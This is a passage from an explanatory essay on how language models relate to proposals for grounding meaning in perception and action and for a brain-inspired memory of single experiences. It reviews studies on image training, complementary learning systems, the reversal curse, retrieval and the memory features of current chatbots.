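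Language models have since done best on meaning that depends little on the senses or movement, which is where the proposal is weakest. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. For features such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, 16 of 28 comparisons gave no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for sensory features and 2 of 20 for features of bodily movement. These ratings measure associations with words, not an understanding of politics or law, but they suggest that text conveys feelings and judgments better than smells and movements. A learner with only text may therefore find *grasping a cup* harder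 to understand than *grasping an idea*.

### What images have added

If text leaves such a gap, images should help fill it. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) points out that in the study by Xu and colleagues, the two models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on vision-related features. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so images may not be the reason.

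Images may not be necessary either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's sensory and motor ratings of words. Before this, the model's visual ratings had no positive correlation with people's, although it can process images. The training raised the correlation between its overall pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ones. But training it to answer sensory questions barely improved its ratings, so the model may have learned how to rate words more than what things feel like.

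Pairs of models that differ mainly in their training on images offer a better test. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 questions about the senses that people can answer by imagining, such as whether the elbows are higher than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. Across four pairs of models, those with vision scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) reports a clearer benefit in text-only tests, where Meta's Llama models with vision did better than their counterparts without it, especially on questions about concrete things. This is puzzling, because Meta said when it released the vision models that it had left the language model's weights unchanged.

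Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, looked for the benefit where it should be largest. They gave models computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in shuffled order, and asked how many of each there were. The vision models did much better when given the finished picture. With only the code, they did no better than the text-only models their developers had built them from, and their internal vectors contained no more visual structure. The vision models did not form anything like a picture from a description.

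Singh and colleagues then gave a vision model only the code and trained it to produce the internal vectors it would have had with the picture. Its counts improved, even for drawings more complex than those in this training, although it had never received the correct counts. Developers usually train vision models to answer questions about images, but this method is closer to the 2020 sketch, in which language has to help restore what is missing from the picture. The evidence comes from a single artificial task, but it suggests that how a model learns to connect pictures and words matters more than whether it has seen pictures at all.

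Tests of whether images reduce the need for text have been disappointing. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, an amount comparable to a person's experience. In 2024 and 2025 it had a track for models that also learned from images. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced the end of that track because few teams had entered and none had beaten the organizers' baseline models.

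Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, investigated why. They trained models on 100 million words of text, or on 50 million words of text and 50 million words of captions with their images. On a test of grammar, the standard model's score fell from 75.2 to 71.4 per cent when captions and images replaced half the text. In a variant of the model, Hotta and colleagues kept the captions but removed the images. The score was 5.7 points lower than with ordinary text, and restoring the images raised it by about 1.9 points. So the captions probably caused most of the drop, by replacing more varied language. The images may have helped a little, but with three training runs per condition, their true effect could range from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.4.

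This is a narrow test of the 2020 proposal. The model received only a single vector for each image, from an already trained vision system, and grammar is not the part of language that sight should help most. A child also sees events unfold and can act on them. But nobody in the competition has so far shown that pictures make up for missing text.

### Language before grounding, and processing in one direction

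Hill and colleagues' agent learned words, sights and actions together, starting from nothing. Developers have since built agents that learn language before they learn to act. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, follows instructions in 3D video games. Its developers started with Gemini, which had already learned from huge amounts of text and images, and trained it to act. Such an agent connects language to action, as the 2020 paper proposed. But because it learns language first, we can't tell from it whether learning to act earlier would have reduced the amount of text it needed.

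In the 2025 interview for the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, McClelland said that today's models also differ from the brain in working only from input to output. They lack the two-way interaction that Rumelhart and McClelland had tried to capture in their early work. A network that recognizes a poodle in a photograph passes information only forward through its many layers. In the brain, McClelland argued, the parts of a thought support one another until the thought feels coherent, though neuroscientists still debate what the backward connections do.

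This need not conflict with the 2020 paper's praise of BERT for mutual constraint satisfaction, because BERT is two-way only in how its words influence one another. Its later stages of processing never change the results of earlier ones, whereas backward connections in a brain allow this. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can partly make up for the lack by rereading and correcting their own words.

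The variant that Hotta and colleagues tested comes a little closer to what McClelland has in mind, because it passes its results through the same twelve layers four times. It scored about one point higher than the standard model on grammar, but that difference could be due to chance. Its score also fell just as much as the standard model's when captions and images replaced half of the text. The variant reads only from left to right, so it lacks even BERT's two-way influence among words.

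## The proposed memory for single experiences

Suppose the volleyball game in the story of the cooler took up a whole chapter before John came back for his beer. A reader would still expect the beer to be gone, but a model with attention would predict this only if the sentence about the theft were still within its context span, because the model has no record of anything outside it. GPT-3's span was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. McClelland and colleagues therefore proposed a memory for single experiences, modelled on the brain's medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus.

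### What damage to the medial temporal lobe takes away

Much of what psychologists know about this region comes from patients with damage to it. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient whose surgery had removed large parts of the region on both sides of the brain. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) summarize this case and later ones in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. HM's intellect and memories of the distant past were intact, but he had a profound deficit in memory for events after the operation and in the weeks and months before it.

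Patients with such damage have great trouble learning arbitrary pairs of words, and they struggle to learn new vocabulary and to follow long stories. But they can acquire skills through practice, such as tracing a figure while watching it in a mirror. After studying strings from an artificial grammar, they are as good as other people at judging whether a new string fits it. Simple recurrent networks learn the same kind of structure, also through gradual changes to their connections.

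McClelland and colleagues compared GPT-3 with such a patient. GPT-3 could use a newly introduced word properly in the next sentence, but it lost the word when its context was reset. The comparison is apt for new facts, but a patient's brain continues to learn slowly from experience, whereas GPT-3's weights did not change while people used it.

### Why one learner may not be enough

The 1995 paper set out the theory of complementary learning systems, which explains why a brain might need a slow learner and a fast one. The difficulty is that a network stores all its knowledge in the same weights. A toy network with two weights is enough to show what can go wrong. It estimates whether an animal can fly:

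fly = w_bird · bird + w_penguin · penguin

A robin has bird = 1 and penguin = 0. If the weights start at 1 and 0, the network's output for whether a robin can fly is 1, which is correct. A penguin has a 1 for both inputs, so its output is also 1, but it should be 0. The usual learning rule changes both active weights by the same amount. If the network trains on the penguin alone until it gets the answer right, the weights end up at 0.5 and −0.5. The robin's output then falls to 0.5, so the network has partly forgotten that robins fly.

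If training alternates between the two birds, the weights move towards 1 and −1, which gives the right answer for both. This takes many rounds because each one removes only part of the error. *Age of Acquisition Effect* reports that McClelland and co-workers found the same contrast in a larger network. When trained on penguins alone, the network learned the new facts quickly but lost older knowledge, which is called catastrophic interference. Davis and Gaskell (2009) apply the same reasoning to vocabulary in *A complementary systems account of word learning*, arguing that such a network can learn new words only slowly, mixed with old ones.

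Overlapping representations cause the interference, but they also let the network generalize. A model can handle *settee* because its representation overlaps with that of *couch*, and learning about penguins disrupts what the model knows about robins because both are birds. A fast learner needs representations that overlap very little. In the theory, the medial temporal lobe converts each experience into a sparse pattern, in which only a few neurons are active, so that two experiences share few connections. It can then make large changes after a single event without damaging other memories. However, an experience stored this way is of little help with similar cases.

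In the theory, replay connects the two learning systems. The medial temporal lobe reactivates a recent experience in the neocortex, and each repetition changes the connections there slightly. Other experiences occur between the repetitions, so the neocortex adds the new knowledge without displacing the old. McClelland and colleagues explained in December 2019 that daily life can have the same effect. For example, someone with a pet numbat sees it every day among many other things.

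The best evidence for such a transfer comes from forgetting after damage to the region. People with this damage often remember events from long before it better than events from shortly before it, and in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two studies with rats, damage within a day of an experience left no measurable memory of it, while later damage left much more. Ordinary forgetting cannot explain this, since it would make the older memory weaker. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* also reports recordings that show the hippocampus repeating waking patterns of activity at higher speed during rest and sleep.

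Researchers still disagree about how complete the transfer is. On some accounts, certain memories depend on the hippocampus for life. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* tries to reconcile these accounts with the standard one. The neocortex can also absorb new facts quickly when they fit existing knowledge. The toy network shows why this is possible, since it would need no change to handle a new bird that can fly.

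### How a model would remember a numbat

A numbat is a small Australian marsupial that eats termites, and few people outside Australia have heard of it. In the July 2020 proposal, a model that met one would store and recall the experience as follows:

1. The model receives a picture of the animal with a text that gives its name and diet. The object, language and context subsystems each form a representation.
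2. A further network compresses these representations, together with the picture and text, into one vector and puts it in a slot of an external memory.
3. Much later, a numbat appears in a picture without a name. The state of the object subsystem forms a query.
4. Attention compares the query with every slot, just as it compares a query with the words of a sentence. If only one slot matches closely, it gets nearly all the weight, and its contents go back to the subsystems. The model now has the name and the termites.

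The query could equally start from the word, from the context or from any combination of these.

In December 2019, McClelland and colleagues named the differentiable neural computer as one possible basis for this memory. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, compare its memory to the random-access memory of an ordinary computer, except that the network learns how to read and write it. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, report that the network learned to answer questions about family trees and a map of the London Underground. McClelland and colleagues considered a separate slot for each memory a useful simplification, though they did not think the brain works this way. They added that a machine with unlimited slots could remember more than a person.

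Both manuscripts describe how the brain moves memories into the neocortex, but their proposed model includes no equivalent process. They sketch only how the model would store and retrieve memories.

### Learning a word in one exposure

In September 2020, before PNAS had published the paper, Felix Hill and other DeepMind researchers tested several memories of this kind in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020). They placed a simulated agent in a 3D room with three objects. When the agent looked at an object, it received a sentence such as *This is a dax*. The program then moved everything to new positions and gave an instruction such as *Pick up a dax*. It reassigned the nonsense names in every episode, so the agent could not learn them gradually and had to remember what it had just seen and heard.

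The table shows how often each design picked the right object after a billion steps of training. Each agent also had to reconstruct its visual and language input from its internal state. Without this extra task, none of the designs did better than chance.

| Memory design | Steps it could hold | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, internal state only | – | 61% |
| Differentiable neural computer | 1,024 | 64% |
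| Transformer (attention over past steps) | 1,024 | 98% |
| Dual-coding memory | 1,024 | 98% |
| Transformer | 100 | 73% |
| Dual-coding memory | 100 | 98% |
| Random choice | – | 33% |

The differentiable neural computer did little better than the network with no external memory, and both varied greatly from one training run to the next. The computer blends sight and language into a single vector before storing them. The dual-coding memory, which Hill and colleagues designed for this study, stores the two separately. It compares the query with the stored language and returns the view that went with it, so the word *dax* directly retrieves the sight of the dax. A transformer can also learn to keep the two separate. This result supports the July 2020 sketch's general idea of a memory that links words and sights, but counts against one detail, the compression of everything into one vector.

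The transformer had a context span longer than an episode (usually 80 to 120 steps) and no separate store. Its disadvantage appeared only when Hill and colleagues cut the span to about the length of an episode. For short experiences, then, a long enough context span can do the same job as an external memory.

After training with 20 objects, the agent did almost as well with objects it had never seen. It could follow *put the dax on the bed*, which combines a name it had learned a minute earlier with words for actions and furniture that it had learned slowly. When the room held more objects than in training, its success rate fell to about 70 per cent with five objects and 50 per cent with eight. When it had to pick a different object of the same kind, such as another chair after seeing one, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Training on this skill raised the figure to 88 per cent.

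The agent needed a billion steps of practice before it could learn a word from one exposure, and it never had to remember a word from one episode to the next. The experiment therefore tests fast storage but not the transfer to slow learning, which Hill and colleagues left for future work.

### Latent learning and the reversal curse

Five years later, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) proposed another reason for having such a memory. McClelland wrote it with four researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper starts from experiments with rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food and water in a maze. If it is hungry when it returns, it runs straight to the food. The rat learned where the food was even though this was irrelevant to its goals at the time, which psychologists call latent learning. Damage to the hippocampus impairs this ability in some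 experiments but not all.

Language models can fail at something similar, known as the reversal curse. Suppose that a model has learned *Plato taught Aristotle* from its training text, and has never read the fact the other way round. Lampinen and colleagues expect the following:

| Question | Sentence in the context | Sentence only in past training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
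| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

Training on *Plato taught Aristotle* strengthens whatever helps the model produce *Aristotle* after *Plato taught*, but doesn't require it to produce *Plato* from *Aristotle*. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use it in either direction, because it has learned from other examples how to reverse a relation. If a memory brought the original sentence back into the context, it would be easy for the model to produce *Plato* from *Aristotle*.

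To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training data gave nearly all of the facts in both directions, but 200 in only one. An ordinary model could recall those 200 facts in the direction it had learned, but scored close to zero on the reversed versions. A model with retrieval answered the reversed versions very well. The results were similar for secret codes. The ordinary model could recite a code's definition and apply any definition it was shown, but it could not use from memory the parts of a code that it had not used in training.

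To test navigation, Lampinen and colleagues put 20 objects in each of many mazes and trained an agent to go to 15 of them. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. When they later told it to find one of these five, retrieval helped significantly, but the agent still did much worse than with familiar targets because a long route is harder to reuse than a single fact.

These results depend on an oracle, meaning that the program itself chose at least one memory containing the needed information, usually mixed it with a few irrelevant ones, and placed them all in the model's context. In one version of the maze task, it supplied only relevant memories, from the same or a nearby starting point. The model never had to search for the right experience among thousands, which is where human memory often fails. The results therefore set an upper limit on the benefit of a system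 that must find the relevant memories itself. Irrelevant memories produced no gain, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement.

The model needed practice to use the right memory, even when an oracle supplied it. In the main experiment, an eighth of the training sequences contained a fact and its reverse together, so the model could learn to use one part of a text to predict another. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these sequences, the model with retrieval got only about 12 per cent of the reversals right. On the codes, without similar practice, it got about 6 per cent. A fast memory therefore depends on skills that the slow learner has to acquire first.

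The original argument for a fast store was that it protects old knowledge while the neocortex learns new knowledge. On that view, a memory is mostly unnecessary once the neocortex has absorbed it. Lampinen and colleagues give a reason to keep the record: moving a fact into the weights may fix it in the form the learner encountered. Training on reversed versions of each fact could help, but someone would have to guess which versions will matter. The near-zero scores poorly predict how leading models perform, because those models have usually read well-known facts in many forms. Even the small ordinary models did fairly well when the training data contained strong associations.

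### Retrieval without an oracle

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, let the model find its own memories. They used two versions of GPT-2, a large one trained on web text and a small one trained on 50 million words of the kind that children hear. For each position in a body of text, they stored the model's internal vector and the word that came next. During a test, the program looked up the 16 stored vectors nearest to the current one and turned their next words into a prediction, p_memory, in which nearer neighbours counted more. It then mixed this with the model's own prediction:

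p = 0.25 · p_memory + 0.75 · p_model

A model passed a test item if it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. With retrieval, the large model's score on relative clauses rose from 0.41 to 0.70 for rare words and from 0.89 to 0.95 for common words, which reduced the gap between them from 0.48 to 0.25. The small model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.65 for rare words and barely changed for common words.

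Retrieved sentences helped mainly when they had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Searching by meaning alone was mostly useless. This gives some support to the idea that specific memories can compensate for weak general knowledge. However, 16 neighbours worked better than one for rare words in every test, so the benefit came from pooling several experiences rather than recalling a single one. Liu and Kim also acknowledge that their system does not model storing new experiences as they happen or consolidating them.

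### What current products remember

Developers have since dealt with the cooler problem in three main ways. The simplest is a longer context span. In February 2024, Google announced a span of a million tokens for Gemini 1.5, nearly 500 times GPT-3's. That is enough for several novels, so the mention of the beer would stay within the span even if a very long passage about John's volleyball game followed it.

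Another is retrieval-augmented generation, introduced in 2020. A program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. Lampinen and colleagues present their results partly as an explanation of why this works.

The third is saved memory, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2024 so that a detail from one conversation could reappear in another. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations more generally. In September 2025 Anthropic gave developers a tool that lets Claude write notes to files and read them in later sessions. With a saved note about numbats, a model could recover the animal's name and diet after a reset that would have erased them from GPT-3. But these notes are mostly text, whereas the 2020 proposal would store the animal's appearance together with the content of its description.

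All three methods put information into the context without changing the model's weights. They provide the theory's fast learning system but not the transfer to its slow one. Some researchers do briefly train a model on the documents it has retrieved, but this helps it answer the current question without building lasting knowledge. Companies also train later models on some of their users' conversations. This is closer to consolidation, since the training mixes each conversation with a huge amount of other material, but its purpose is to improve the model for everyone rather than to preserve what happened to one user.

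For many purposes, a store of notes may be better than consolidation, because the model can use a retrieved fact more flexibly than one in its weights. Notes are less useful when a lesson depends on many experiences together. A doctor who has seen a thousand patients can recognize a common illness without recalling any of them, but a model that relies on notes has to retrieve the relevant cases every time.
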